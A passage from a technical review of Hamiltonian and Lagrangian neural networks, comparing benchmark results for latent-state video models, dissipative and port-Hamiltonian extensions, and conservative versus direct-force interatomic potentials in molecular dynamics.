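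All the models that inferred a latent state used the same encoder and decoder design and differed only in the part that advances the state. The Hamiltonian model had separate kinetic and potential networks and a leapfrog integrator. The Lagrangian model had a learned mass matrix and took about five times as long per training step as the others. In training, these models inferred a state from 5 frames and reconstructed 60. The test rollouts lasted 256 to 1,000 steps, and the score was the valid prediction time as a fraction of that length.

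The table gives each model's average rank over the 17 datasets, where 1 is best, and its forward score on two of them. The rankings cover seven models for forward prediction and four for backward prediction.

| Model | Average rank, forwards | Average rank, backwards | Two bodies | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian | 4.47 | 2.59 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Lagrangian | 4.18 | 2.12 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
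| Neural ODE | 2.88 | 3.47 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Neural ODE trained in both time directions | 2.47 | 1.41 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Residual next-step predictor | 3.0 | – | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Next-step predictor, not residual | 5.65 | – | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Recurrent network | 5.65 | – | 0.69 | 0.20 |

Both energy-based models ranked behind the residual next-step predictor, which has none of the four assumptions built into an HNN. Even on the single pendulum, the Hamiltonian model scored 0.11, below the residual predictor at 0.13 and the Neural ODE trained in both directions at 0.45.

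On 11 of the 17 datasets, no model stayed accurate for even half of the test, so many of the ranks behind the averages only compare models that failed. Botev and colleagues also conclude that modelling time as continuous helps, but the evidence for that is weak. The Neural ODE scored higher than the residual predictor on eight datasets, lower on six and the same on three.

The two-body result shows most clearly how an energy-based model can fail. Over the 60 frames it was trained to reconstruct, the Hamiltonian model had a slightly lower image error than the residual predictor, 0.21 against 0.28 in the same units. Over the next 60 frames, its error rose to 18, while the residual predictor's rose only to 0.59. The Lagrangian model had the lowest error on the training frames, 0.02, but its error then rose to 2.39. Both energy-based models had learned an energy that fit the training frames but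 gave the wrong motion soon afterwards.

Matching pennies is a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. As each side shifts towards whatever has been winning, the mix of strategies goes round in cycles, much like an orbit. The models' input was a table of the probabilities of each pair of choices rather than an image, and the true state can be read off the table exactly. Making the encoder's job easy is not enough for the Hamiltonian model to do well, however. In rock-paper-scissors, which has the same kind of input, it scored 0.10, while the residual predictor scored 0.24 and the Lagrangian model 0.59. Botev and colleagues leave the reason for the physics-based models' weaker results as an open problem.

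On the spring, friction widened the gap between the Hamiltonian model and the two ordinary models. With varied colours and no friction, the Hamiltonian model scored 0.52, the Neural ODE 0.52 and the residual predictor 0.56. With friction, the Neural ODE rose to 0.98 and the residual predictor to 0.94, while the Hamiltonian model fell to 0.41. A damped spring slows towards rest, which makes its later frames easier to predict for any model that can represent the energy loss. For a mass of 0.5, friction removes about a quarter of the energy within a single 60-frame training clip, which is too much for a model to leave out. On the two damped pendulum datasets, every model did poorly, with forward scores between 0.00 and 0.30.

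### Running the motion backwards

One advantage Botev and colleagues claim for the energy-based models is that, when they learn a dataset well, their long predictions vary less from one trajectory to another. The forward scores only weakly support this. The Hamiltonian model did well on just two datasets, the plain spring and matching pennies. On the spring, three ordinary models were equally consistent. On matching pennies, the Hamiltonian model's standard deviation was 0.25, compared with 0.33 for the Neural ODE and 0.28 for the version trained in both directions.

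Hamiltonian models can also run backwards without extra training. Any vector-field network can in principle do this by taking negative time steps, but the ordinary Neural ODE scored 0.06 or less backwards on every dataset. A likely reason is that a plain network learns to pull slightly wrong latent states back towards those in its training data. This helps when time runs forwards, but with negative steps the same dynamics push the states away. A Hamiltonian model preserves phase-space volume, so it cannot pull states together in every direction at once.

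When run backwards, the Hamiltonian model scored 1.00 on the spring and 0.86 on matching pennies, but below 0.4 on all the other datasets, so its built-in ability to run backwards is of limited use.

Training a Neural ODE in both time directions brought most of the same benefit without an energy function. The loss covers rollouts with both positive and negative time steps, so it penalises a field that works in only one direction. On the two-body system, this raised the backward score from 0.00 to 0.94. It also improved forward prediction on the pendulum, from 0.26 to 0.45, and on matching pennies. On the damped spring, however, the forward score dropped from 0.98 to 0.26. A damped spring gains energy when run backwards, and small errors grow with it, which probably made that training harder.

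### Good images from the wrong dynamics

Most earlier studies judged such models by how closely their images matched the recording. Higgins and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the benchmark, tested whether that measure indicates how well a model has learned the motion.

Their alternative, SyMetric, first fits a function that recovers the true positions and momenta from the latent state, and measures how much of the variation it explains. It then tests whether this function preserves the symplectic structure, apart from a constant factor. The spring encoder with P = e^p would pass the first test and fail the second. A model passes if the function explains more than 90 per cent of the variation and its deviation from symplectic structure is below 0.05. SyMetric needs the true states of about 100 short trajectories, so it can be used mainly for simulations.

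Higgins and colleagues tested how closely several measures tracked valid prediction time among the best fifth of their trained models. Image error over the training length had a rank correlation of 0.07 with valid prediction time, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Image error over the following 60 frames had a correlation of 0.33, and the two parts of SyMetric had correlations between 0.37 and 0.59, depending on how the researchers fitted the function.

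They also used SyMetric to improve an earlier model, the Hamiltonian Generative Network. The new version has a simpler latent state, trains on prediction instead of reconstruction, and trains in both time directions. Averaged over 13 datasets, it stayed accurate for at least 267 steps forwards and 178 backwards, compared with 11 and 0 for the original. On the pendulum with varied colours, the original had lower image error over the training length but lost track of the motion after about 6 steps, compared with 23 for the new version. Both versions conserve a learned energy, so conservation can't explain the improvement. Because the changes were made together, it's hard to say which mattered most.

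The benchmark's Hamiltonian model was also far better than the original network. It followed the spring for the whole test, while the original followed it for about 6 steps. The benchmark model's low ranking therefore wasn't just due to a poor early design.

Only models trained on the two spring datasets passed SyMetric. On the two-body dataset, the improved network stayed accurate for an average of 447 steps but still failed, and its latent motion looked quite unlike the true motion. The model trained on the spring with varied colours passed, but its images diverged from the recording after a few hundred steps because the encoder had got the starting state slightly wrong, which put the oscillation out of phase. The accuracy of a predicted video is therefore weak evidence of whether the model has learned the correct energy.

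### Latent Hamiltonian models in 2026

Interest has revived with world models, networks that predict how a scene will change, often in response to an agent's actions. *Physically Native World Models* (2026) argues that Hamiltonian dynamics would make their latent states easier to interpret and their long rollouts more stable, but it is a position paper without experiments.

*LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) compares three predictors while keeping the encoder and latent state the same: a Hamiltonian leapfrog step, a plain network of the same size, and a transformer. All three were trained on 8-step rollouts to predict the encoder's output for future frames, without a decoder. The encoder provides only the position-like half of the latent state, and a fixed formula computes the other half as the rate of change of the first over four frames. This exact rule replaces the 2019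 auxiliary loss.

The table gives the average position error at the longest rollout, in radians for the first two systems and the cart pole. The last column is a baseline that needs no model. It gives the error from repeating the starting position or always predicting the average, whichever is lower.

| System | Steps | Hamiltonian | Plain network | Transformer | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
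| Pendulum | 70 | 0.78 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.26 |
| Pendulum with a motor | 70 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| Spring | 50 | 0.074 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Two bodies | 70 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 1.46 |
| Cart pole | 70 | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.29 |

The Hamiltonian step did best on four systems, though its lead over the transformer on the cart pole was smaller than the variation between training runs. Its errors on the pendulums were still large, at 45 degrees or more. Early on, after 10 steps, both comparison models were more accurate on the motorised pendulum and the cart pole.

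Yalovetzky and colleagues attribute the gain to a fault in the ordinary predictors, which gradually make different rollouts more alike. If the spread between rollouts shrinks by 1 per cent per step, the loss is hard to notice over 8 training steps, when 92 per cent of the spread remains, but after 50 steps only about 60 per cent is left. On the spring, predictions that varied too little accounted for about 80 per cent of the ordinary predictors' squared position error, compared with 5 per cent of the Hamiltonian predictor's.

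This mechanism depends on preserving volume rather than energy. The Hamiltonian predictor still had the lowest long-range error on the motor-driven pendulum, even though the motor adds and removes energy. But preserving total volume isn't enough, because the pendulum's true states fill only a thin surface in the 64-dimensional latent space. A predictor with random weights also preserves total volume, but it squeezed or stretched patches of this surface to between 0.32 and 5.09 times the correct size, depending on the system.

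The integrator mattered a great deal. When Yalovetzky and colleagues kept the kinetic and potential networks but replaced leapfrog with Euler's method, the pendulum error after 30 steps rose from 0.46 to 1.29 radians, worse than guessing. But, as in the studies with measured states, they did not compare their model with a network that outputs a position-dependent force directly. Leapfrog would preserve volume with that network too, so any difference would come from the learned energy.

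The two-body system remained difficult to predict, as it had been in 2021. The result in the table uses frames 0.2 time units apart. At the benchmark's original spacing of 0.05, the Hamiltonian predictor's error was 0.47, while the other predictors' errors were between 0.05 and 0.09. At that spacing, eight steps cover at most 6 per cent of an orbit, which Yalovetzky and colleagues consider too little to reveal the force. The 60-frame clips of 2021 would have covered less than half an orbit, so short arcs may have contributed to that failure too. But the ordinary predictors did better on the same arcs, perhaps because bodies in a nearly circular orbit move at a steady rate, which a network can extrapolate without modelling the force.

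A better encoder helped more than the Hamiltonian step. LeWorldModel, an existing model with a transformer predictor, was more accurate than the Hamiltonian model on four of the five systems when its encoder read three frames at once. It was also better for planning, bringing the motorised pendulum to a given angle and speed in 64 per cent of attempts, compared with 30 per cent for the Hamiltonian model. Yalovetzky and colleagues propose combining the two approaches, but nobody has tested this yet.

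Other recent video models show smaller benefits. The model in *Lagrangian–Hamiltonian Flows for Video Prediction and Image Generation* (Hu, 2026) moves image content along Hamiltonian flows and matches the accuracy of other recurrent models with less computation.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Latent Dynamics for Long-Horizon Embodied World Models*, insert a Hamiltonian step with learned damping into existing video models. In simulation, for models trained on 10 frames, the step cut the squared image error by 7 per cent at 10 frames and by 15 per cent at 60. The object's predicted motion became smoother, as its acceleration error fell by 16 per cent, but its predicted position hardly improved, with an error of 6.21 against 6.22 after 30 frames. On simulated kitchen tasks for robots, the success rate rose from 66.7 to 68.5 per cent. Because the damping lets the learned energy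 fall, these modest gains aren't evidence for strict conservation.

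## What happens when the real system gains or loses energy?

A pure HNN cannot represent friction, so the usual fix is to add a force to Hamilton's equations that lets the learned energy change. Networks with such a force can predict damped motion well. But if the force can take any form, nothing constrains the energy any more, and the network may do no better than a plain network that predicts acceleration.

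### Why an HNN's orbits cannot spiral inwards

As before, the equations of the damped pendulum are

dq/dt = p,  dp/dt = −sin q − λp.

The divergence of this field is −λ at every state, so the area of a patch of starting states shrinks as e^(−λt). An HNN's motion preserves that area, so it differs from the field's motion everywhere, including in the middle of the training data.

Almost all the real orbits spiral towards the same resting state. If the learned energy Ĥ stayed constant along each of them, it would have the same value everywhere as at rest. Its slopes would then all be zero, and the predicted pendulum would never move.

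For small swings, we can work out the closest an HNN can get. If the training states cover a disc evenly, the least-squares fit is

Ĥ = (q² + p²)/2 + (λ/2)qp.

With λ = 0.1 and a disc of radius 1, the average squared error in the rates is only 0.00125. However, the contours of this Ĥ are closed ellipses, so the predicted pendulum's true energy oscillates by about 5 per cent either side of its middle value and never decays, while the real pendulum loses almost half its energy in every swing.

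This limit applies to the measured position and momentum. A damped oscillator does have a Hamiltonian if we replace p with P = e^(λt)p and let the energy depend on time:

H(q, P, t) = e^(−λt)P²/2 + e^(λt)q²/2.

*Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System* describes an HNN trained this way, with time as an extra input. The method requires knowing λ to calculate P, and H is the ordinary energy multiplied by e^(λt), so it is no longer conserved. The exponential factor also made the late training points dominate the squared-error loss, and the network failed to learn the motion. The researchers then switched to a loss that gives large errors less weight, enlarged the training set and rescaled the inputs.

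### The real pendulum of 2019

Greydanus and colleagues tested their original HNN on a recording of a real pendulum with slight friction. They had only one trajectory, so they trained on the first four fifths and tested on the rest. Because the pendulum was slowing down, the test covered slightly lower energies than most of the training data.

The HNN fitted the rates of change worse than the plain network, with a test loss of 0.0060 against 0.0022. Its training loss was also higher, 0.0092 against 0.0027, as we would expect if its structure prevented it from representing the true motion. In the rollout, the energy of its predicted motion stayed roughly constant while the real pendulum's energy fell.

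Even so, the HNN's squared energy error was 0.014, 28 times lower than the plain network's 0.39. Friction removed little energy during the short test, much less than the plain network's error in predicting it. The HNN would lose this advantage on a long enough recording, because the real pendulum eventually stops while the HNN predicts that it keeps swinging. Greydanus and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation and say that friction needs a separate model.

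### Adding a force or damping term

The simplest repair leaves the position equation alone and adds a force to the momentum equation:

dq/dt = ∂Ĥ/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂Ĥ/∂q + g(q, p)u.

Here u is a control input, such as a motor's torque, and the network learns g, which describes how u affects the system. For friction, we can fix u at 1 and let g be the friction force. The learned energy changes at the rate (∂Ĥ/∂p)ᵀgu, which is velocity times force, or power.

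A port-Hamiltonian network restricts the friction so that it can only remove energy. Its equation is

ds/dt = (J − R)∇Ĥ + Gu, where R = [0, 0; 0, D].

The "port" is the term Gu, through which energy enters or leaves under outside control. The damping matrix D is symmetric and never has a negative eigenvalue. With u = 0, the J term cancels as before, which leaves

dĤ/dt = −(∂Ĥ/∂p)ᵀ D (∂Ĥ/∂p) ≤ 0.

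For the pendulum, D = λ and the right-hand side is −λp². Designers can guarantee the sign of D in several ways. *Comparing model representations and fitting methods for port-Hamiltonian system identification* (2026) gives each damped coordinate its own small network, whose final function outputs only positive values.

As with conservation, this guarantee holds outside the training data but doesn't ensure accuracy there. The learned energy must fall, but it may fall at the wrong rate. The guarantee also assumes exact integration. *PHAST* (Bhardwaj and Bajaj, 2026) advances the state with half a step of damping, a leapfrog step and another half step of damping. For one coordinate with mass M, each damping half-step multiplies the momentum by 1 − hD/(2M). If hD/(2M) exceeds 2, this factor is below −1, and the damping half-step adds energy.

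### What a flexible force gives up

If g can be any function of position and momentum, the network doesn't have to learn the potential energy in Ĥ. It could learn Ĥ = p²/2 and represent all the forces in g. For the pendulum, g would then be −sin q − λp, and the model would be a second-order Neural ODE with no constraint on its energy. It would predict exactly the same motion as a model with the correct potential and g = −λp, so the recordings can't show which way of dividing the forces between Ĥ and g is right.

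Seabourne and Cicirello (2026), in *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, write the friction force as −D(q, v)v, where q is position, v is velocity and the matrix D has only positive eigenvalues. This force vanishes when the system is at rest, so the network can't use it to account for gravity. They prove that the mass matrix, the potential (apart from a constant) and the friction are then unique, provided that we know exactly how the system responds to every applied force in every state. Recordings of free motion aren't enough, because multiplying all three by the same number leaves the motion unchanged. The formula covers any force that always opposes motion and vanishes at rest, but not static friction or friction that depends on past motion.

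Bhardwaj and Bajaj show that a model can predict well even when it gets the friction badly wrong. They simulated a pendulum whose damping varied between 0.3 and 0.8 depending on its angle, and gave the models only positions. In one version they supplied the potential energy and let the network learn the damping.

| Limit on the variable part of the damping | Squared rollout error after 100 steps | Average error in the damping |
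|---|---|---|
| None | 0.059 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.06 |

Without a limit, the error in the estimated damping was larger than the largest true damping value, yet the rollouts were slightly better. The limit of 0.5 matched the true variation in damping, so choosing it required knowing that variation beforehand.

On the same pendulum, a version that also had to learn the potential had a rollout error of 0.30. The best of six ordinary sequence models averaged 0.44, but its runs varied so much that the gap is weak evidence for the Hamiltonian structure. Supplying the potential made a much larger difference. Bhardwaj and Bajaj did not compare their model with a Neural ODE, and their rollouts started from new random states but ran no longer than the training trajectories.

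### Forced Hamiltonian models against second-order networks

In 2022, Gruver and colleagues added drag to their pendulum systems and compared an HNN, a second-order Neural ODE and Symplectic ODE-Net, which has a forcing term. The HNN fitted the data poorly. The second-order Neural ODE matched Symplectic ODE-Net with far fewer parameters and much less computation.

Seabourne and Cicirello (2026) report results more favourable to a learned energy. They simulated a chaotic double pendulum with friction between 0 and 200 per cent of the level they had estimated for a real one in their laboratory. Four networks trained on 445 trajectories of 11.7 seconds, then predicted 5-second stretches of new ones. The score is the time until the lower arm's predicted angle is half a turn from its true angle, or 5 seconds if that never happens. They also tested the networks on the real pendulum after training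 them on only five trajectories.

| Network | Simulated, full friction: time to divergence | Simulated, full friction: squared energy error | Real pendulum: time to divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, force must oppose motion | 4.16 s | 0.0000032 | 1.75 s |
| Lagrangian, free force | 3.88 s | 0.0000049 | 1.64 s |
| Second-order Neural ODE | 3.28 s | 0.000011 | 1.48 s |
| Lagrangian, no friction | 1.59 s | 0.00084 | 1.51 s |

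When the simulation had no friction, the conserving Lagrangian network did about as well as the other two Lagrangian networks. At 5 per cent of the full friction, it had already lost its whole advantage over the second-order Neural ODE. Friction at that level was on average about 50,000 times weaker than gravity. Chaos makes the test unusually sensitive, but the result shows that very little friction can cancel the benefit of exact conservation.

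The free-force network has no guarantee about energy and could have learned the same function as the second-order Neural ODE, but it did better at every non-zero friction level. Its advantage therefore probably comes from learning a mass matrix and a potential, which are simpler functions of the angles than the accelerations are. Requiring the force to oppose motion gave a further, smaller gain. This requirement also prevented the instability seen in a few of the Neural ODE's predictions for the real pendulum.

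On an industrial robot arm with six joints, a plain network did almost as well as the network with a restricted force. The task was to calculate the motor torques for a known motion, with no rollout. The restricted-force network explained 88.8 per cent of the variation in torque, the plain network 88.1 per cent, the free-force network 74.4 per cent and the conserving network 57.5 per cent. Seabourne and Cicirello gave the restricted-force network an extra term for friction at low speeds, which may account for some of its lead over the free-force network.

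According to the paper, the structure improves generalisation to unseen states. Its pendulum tests use new trajectories, but they don't report results separately for energies above the training range.

### Simulated robots

Gruver and colleagues also tested prediction networks on robots simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator often used to train walking and hopping machines. Motors add energy to these systems, and friction and contact with the ground remove it. The team trained a controller for each robot and recorded the robot's behaviour. They then trained the networks on 40,000 snippets of three states each and tested them on 200 trajectories of 200 states each from separate episodes. Each test trajectory lasted about 100 times as long as a training snippet, but the same controllers produced both.

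The HNN did worse than the plain Neural ODE on every robot, and the second-order Neural ODE did best. Gruver and colleagues report that the HNN had trouble fitting even the training data, so its problems started before any long rollout.

Two details of the set-up may have widened the gaps. All the models used Euler's method, with eight small steps per recorded step, and HNNs are worse than plain networks at compensating for its errors. The second-order model also updated position with the average of the old and new velocities, which is more accurate than a plain Euler step and may explain some of its lead. But the plain Neural ODE also outperformed the HNN, with no such advantage over it in the position update.

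### Driven and random motion

In *Learning Deterministic and Stochastic Forced Hamiltonian Systems*, Brantner and Tyranowski extend SympNets to systems with forces by adding a learned force to each shift in momentum. They compare this network with a residual next-step predictor of nearly the same size. For a damped spring and a damped pendulum, they train on 400 starting states and test on 49 new ones inside the same square of phase space, over longer times than in training.

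The forced network had lower average errors in both state and energy at all six friction levels. The gap was clearest when friction was weak. On the spring, both networks were accurate under strong friction, which brought the motion to rest before errors could build up. But the spring networks had only 74 and 72 adjustable parameters, so the comparison provides little evidence about networks of ordinary size.

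They also tested a damped spring with a periodic driving force. The next-step predictor needed 7.6 times as many training trajectories as the forced network to match its performance (4,761 versus 625). Both networks took time as an input and made substantial errors at times beyond the training span, so the researchers used the known period of the driving force to reuse the learned motion for later times.

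In the last experiment, random noise made a damped spring run faster or slower. The forced network again stayed accurate for longer, across 2,401 combinations of new starting states and new noise. It received the actual noise at each step as an input, which is possible in a simulation but rarely with recorded data. None of these tests used energies above the training range. They also don't isolate the benefit of any single assumption of a Hamiltonian model, because the next-step predictor lacked all of them.

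### Rolling without slipping

Some systems conserve energy but still don't fit Hamilton's equations. A disk rolling on a table can reach any position and face any direction, but at each moment it can't slide sideways. Such a restriction on velocities, which no restriction on positions can replace, is called non-holonomic. Puiggros and Phani (2024), in *Hamiltonian-based neural networks for systems under nonholonomic constraints*, model it with

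dp/dt = −∂Ĥ/∂q + A(q)ᵀμ,  A(q)·dq/dt = b(q).

The first equation adds the forces that prevent slipping, whose size is set by the multipliers μ, and the second states the restriction on velocity. Along the true motion, energy changes at the rate bᵀμ. For the disk, b is zero, so energy stays constant, but a pure HNN still can't include the no-slip forces. For a ball on a spinning table, b isn't zero, so the table can add or remove energy.

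Puiggros and Phani train three networks together, one for Ĥ, one for A and b, and one for μ. On the disk, the model closely reproduced a circular path, but it had trained on 48,000 states sampled around that same path, so the test measured interpolation.

### When the momenta are unknown

All these Hamiltonian models need momenta, which can be complicated functions of position and velocity. In later work, Puiggros and Phani (2026), in *Learning momenta for Hamiltonian-based models*, add a network that learns the momentum p̂(q, v) together with the energy. The chain rule gives its rate of change,

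dp̂/dt = (∂p̂/∂q)v + (∂p̂/∂v)a,

where a is the acceleration. The data must therefore include accelerations, which are hard to measure accurately. In the experiments, the researchers calculated them exactly from the known equations.

Different combinations of momentum and energy function can predict the same motion. For example, doubling both leaves the predicted motion unchanged. On a damped system of masses and springs, the learned momenta were roughly the negatives of the usual ones, which implies that the learned energy also had the opposite sign. After a suitable change of coordinates, the learned and usual momenta matched closely on all three test systems (the masses and springs, a double pendulum and the rolling disk).

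The predicted paths also followed the true ones closely, but Puiggros and Phani did not compare their model with any other network. They started the double pendulum at rest with angles of at most 0.5 radians, well inside the training range of 0.85. Training took 19 hours for the double pendulum and 107 hours for the disk.

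## Do simulations of atoms need forces that conserve energy?

Simulations of atoms need forces that conserve energy if they have to keep their energy constant over many steps. In these simulations, a network that outputs forces directly heats the atoms, even when its forces are as accurate as those of a network that derives them from an energy. Accurate direct forces can be good enough for finding stable structures and for some simulations at a fixed temperature, and they take a third to a half of the computing time that forces derived from an energy do.

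### Two ways to calculate a force

Molecular dynamics simulates atoms by calculating the force on each one, moving them all a short step and repeating. A step usually lasts about a femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond. Many interesting processes take nanoseconds or longer, so simulating them takes millions of steps. The forces can come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation, but its computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms. Networks trained on DFT results are orders of magnitude faster, and researchers run them on materials and molecules that aren't in the training data. This makes atomic simulation the largest practical test of built-in conservation.

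Comparing conservative and direct-force models of atoms also comes close to the experiment proposed earlier for separating conservation from the second-order bias, because both take the positions and types of the atoms as input and leave the motion to Newton's equations. A conservative model outputs a potential energy V and uses −∇V as the force, while a direct-force model outputs three force components for each atom.

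Forces are conservative if they do zero total work whenever the atoms move round a closed loop. Forces derived from V always are, because the work they do equals the fall in V, and V returns to its starting value. In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025) rotated and deformed one molecule in liquid water along such a loop. The net work was zero for the conservative models, but between 15 and 410 meV in size for four models that predict forces directly. The typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 26 meV.

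The advantage of direct forces is that they are faster to compute, because they avoid the extra gradient that a learned energy needs at every step. Bigi and colleagues report that conservative forces take 2 to 3 times as much computation as direct ones, and about 3 times as much during training. For 192 atoms of water, one step took 19.4 milliseconds with their conservative model and 8.6 milliseconds with its direct counterpart.

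### Why the water heats up

Checking every closed loop is impossible, but there is a local test. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix that records how each force component changes when each coordinate changes. If the forces come from V, the entries of J are second derivatives of V, so J is symmetric. Bigi and colleagues therefore measure

λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖,

which is 0 for conservative forces and 1 for forces with no conservative part.

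Even a small λ can change the energy substantially over many steps. Suppose a particle in a plane is attached to a spring with force (−x, −y), and a model adds an error of 0.004·(−y, x), which makes λ about 0.004. A particle circling anticlockwise gains 2.5 per cent of its energy on every lap and has about twelve times its initial energy after 100 laps. A particle circling clockwise loses energy at the same rate. Most motions combine the two, and their energy eventually rises because the growing part comes to dominate.

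On water, λ was 0.004 for a direct version of PET, a graph network that Bigi and colleagues trained specifically for water, and 0.015 for ORB, a general-purpose direct-force model trained on other materials. In a constant-energy simulation, the direct PET heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), fast enough to bring room-temperature water to its boiling point in about 10 picoseconds. ORB heated it ten times as fast, while the conservative PET kept the temperature steady.

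This heating is much slower than in the spring example, probably because most motions in water have different frequencies, so the energy gains and losses from an asymmetric force largely cancel. λ is also only a rough guide to the heating rate. Equiformer, another general-purpose direct-force model, had a λ of 0.017 but heated the water about as slowly as the direct PET.

The direct PET's less accurate forces don't explain the heating. Its average force error was 24.8 meV/Å (an ångström, Å, is a tenth of a nanometre), about 30 per cent higher than the conservative version's 19.4 meV/Å. But a simpler conservative model with an error of 41.4 meV/Å also kept the temperature steady.

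Part of the difference in accuracy arises because more distant atoms can affect each force in a conservative model than in one that predicts forces directly. In a conservative model, the force on an atom depends on its neighbours' energies, which depend on their own neighbours. When Bigi and colleagues increased the number of layers that pass information between atoms from two to three, the direct model's error fell by about a quarter and the conservative model's by about a tenth. Comparing the two kinds of model therefore doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of conservation.

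Simulations of graphene, amorphous carbon and aluminium also heated up with ORB and Equiformer, and the graphene simulation with ORB diverged. Bigi and colleagues suggest that graphene may lie outside ORB's training data. If so, the failure illustrates a weakness specific to models that learn conservation from data. A direct-force model's forces are nearly conservative only where they are nearly right, so on an unfamiliar material they may be neither accurate nor conservative. A conservative model may also predict the wrong forces there, but it still derives them from an energy.

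### What a thermostat can repair

Many simulations are meant to keep temperature constant, not energy. They use a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities and can remove the excess heat. Bigi and colleagues tested two kinds on water at 300 K, one that acts on each atom separately and one that rescales all the velocities together. A shorter response time means a stronger thermostat. The table gives the difference from the target temperature in degrees.

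| Thermostat | Response time | Direct PET | ORB | Diffusion with direct PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each atom separately | 1,000 fs | +12.8 | +51 | Slightly too fast |
| Each atom separately | 100 fs | +1.4 | +4.2 | About 1.5 times too slow |
| Each atom separately | 10 fs | +0.1 | +0.4 | About 5 times too slow |
| All atoms together | 10 fs | +0.3 | +1.0 | Too fast |

A strong thermostat on each atom controls the temperature but slows the molecules' movement through the liquid. The simulation then needs more steps to explore the same arrangements, which can cancel the speed advantage of direct forces. It also can't give a realistic rate for any process.

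The thermostat that acts on all atoms together hardly disturbs their motion, but it controls only their average temperature. In a real liquid at equilibrium, the hydrogen and oxygen atoms would have the same temperature. With ORB, the hydrogen settled at 336 K and the oxygen at 230 K. With the direct PET, the hydrogen was about 4 degrees too cold and the oxygen 10 degrees too hot.

Forcing the total energy to stay constant has the same limitation. Bigi and colleagues rescaled the velocities at every step of a direct-force simulation, much like the exact projection described earlier. The energy no longer drifted, but hydrogen and oxygen again had different temperatures. Keeping the total energy of hundreds of atoms constant still allows many errors in how they move.

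### Equal force errors, different simulations

Fu and colleagues compared conservative and direct models with almost equal force errors. They trained small versions of a network called eSEN on MPTrj, a large set of DFT calculations on inorganic crystals. The conservative version had a force error of 43.96 meV/Å and the direct version 43.62.

The next simulations were unlike anything in the training data. MPTrj contains crystals without defects, recorded while they settle into stable structures. The first test used 27 metals, each with one atom missing, at three temperatures. Each of the 81 simulations lasted 100 picoseconds, or 20,000 steps. In the second test, another set of models, trained on small organic molecules, simulated seven much larger molecules for 100,000 steps each. In both tests, energy drifted significantly with the direct versions, while the standard conservative version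 conserved it.

For the metals, a larger average force error can't explain the drift. The comparison is less even for the molecules, where the direct version's force error was 10.98 meV/Å and the conservative version's was 6.36 meV/Å.

Fu and colleagues changed one feature of eSEN at a time, repeated the simulations, and found that deriving the forces from an energy was not enough by itself.

| Version of eSEN | Force error on MPTrj (meV/Å) | Conserved energy, metals | Conserved energy, molecules |
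|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.96 | Yes | Yes |
| Direct forces | 43.62 | No | No |
| Limited number of neighbours | 44.11 | No | No |
| No smooth cutoff | 44.69 | No | No |
| 512 functions to describe distance, not 10 | 48.29 | No | Yes |

A limit on neighbours saves computing time by ignoring all but, say, the 20 nearest atoms. If the 21st atom moves closer than the 20th, it takes that atom's place in the calculation and the learned energy jumps. No force corresponds to that jump, so the atoms gain or lose energy each time it happens. Ignoring every atom beyond a fixed distance can cause a similar problem when an atom crosses that distance. The standard eSEN avoids this by multiplying each neighbour's contribution by a function that falls smoothly to zero at 6 Å.

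Using many functions to describe distance lets the energy vary more sharply as atoms move. A symplectic integrator keeps the total energy nearly constant only if the energy function is smooth enough for the time step. The metal simulations used steps of 5 femtoseconds and the molecular ones 1 femtosecond, which may be why the sharper energy function failed only on the metals.

The force error was almost no help in predicting these failures, since it varied by less than 3 per cent among the first four versions in the table.

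*ALIGNN 2.0* (2026) disputes the importance of the cutoff. In its simulations, energy conservation depended mainly on whether training had converged. With a fully trained compact model of silicon, the energy drifted by only thousandths of a meV per atom per picosecond, while with an under-trained copy it drifted more than a hundred times as much. The two results may be compatible, because an under-trained network could have a rough energy surface whatever its cutoff. But they suggest that if a conservative model drifts, its training should be checked before its cutoff is redesigned.

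### Finding stable structures and vibrations

Many calculations don't simulate how atoms move over time. Geometry optimisation, for example, finds a stable structure by moving the atoms downhill in energy until the forces almost vanish. Non-conservative forces can in principle push the atoms round a loop for ever, so the optimisation may never finish.

Bigi and colleagues counted how often runs with each model finished within 1,000 steps. On liquid water, ORB, which predicts forces directly, succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts, while two general-purpose conservative models, MACE and SevenNet, succeeded in 83 and 88 per cent. On small organic molecules, ORB succeeded in 1 per cent of attempts and the other two in over 90 per cent. These figures overstate the effect of direct forces, because the models differ in many other ways and the stopping criterion was strict. Two closely matched versions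 of PET had more similar success rates on liquid water, at 52 per cent with direct forces and 58 per cent with conservative ones.

Vibrations are a harder test because they depend on how the forces change near a stable structure. The usual method moves an atom slightly and records the change in force. If the movement is too small, even a small error in the forces can be larger than that change. Fu and colleagues collected results for about 10,000 crystals. With movements of 0.01 Å, a direct-force version of Equiformer had an average error of 280 K in the highest vibration frequency, expressed as a temperature. The error was 21 K for a larger eSEN trained on the same dataset. Movements of 0.2 Å reduced Equiformer's error to 58 K. Its predicted heat capacities and entropies also became much more accurate, but the detailed pattern of frequencies was still wrong.

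Those two models identified stable crystals almost equally well, with scores of 0.815 and 0.831 out of 1. On thermal conductivity, where 0 is a perfect score and 2 is the worst, Equiformer scored 1.68 and eSEN scored 0.34. CHGNet, which derives its forces from an energy but still failed the conservation test, scored 1.72. So a model can identify stable crystals well but predict their thermal conductivity poorly, whether or not it derives its forces from an energy.

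### Does scale make direct forces good enough?

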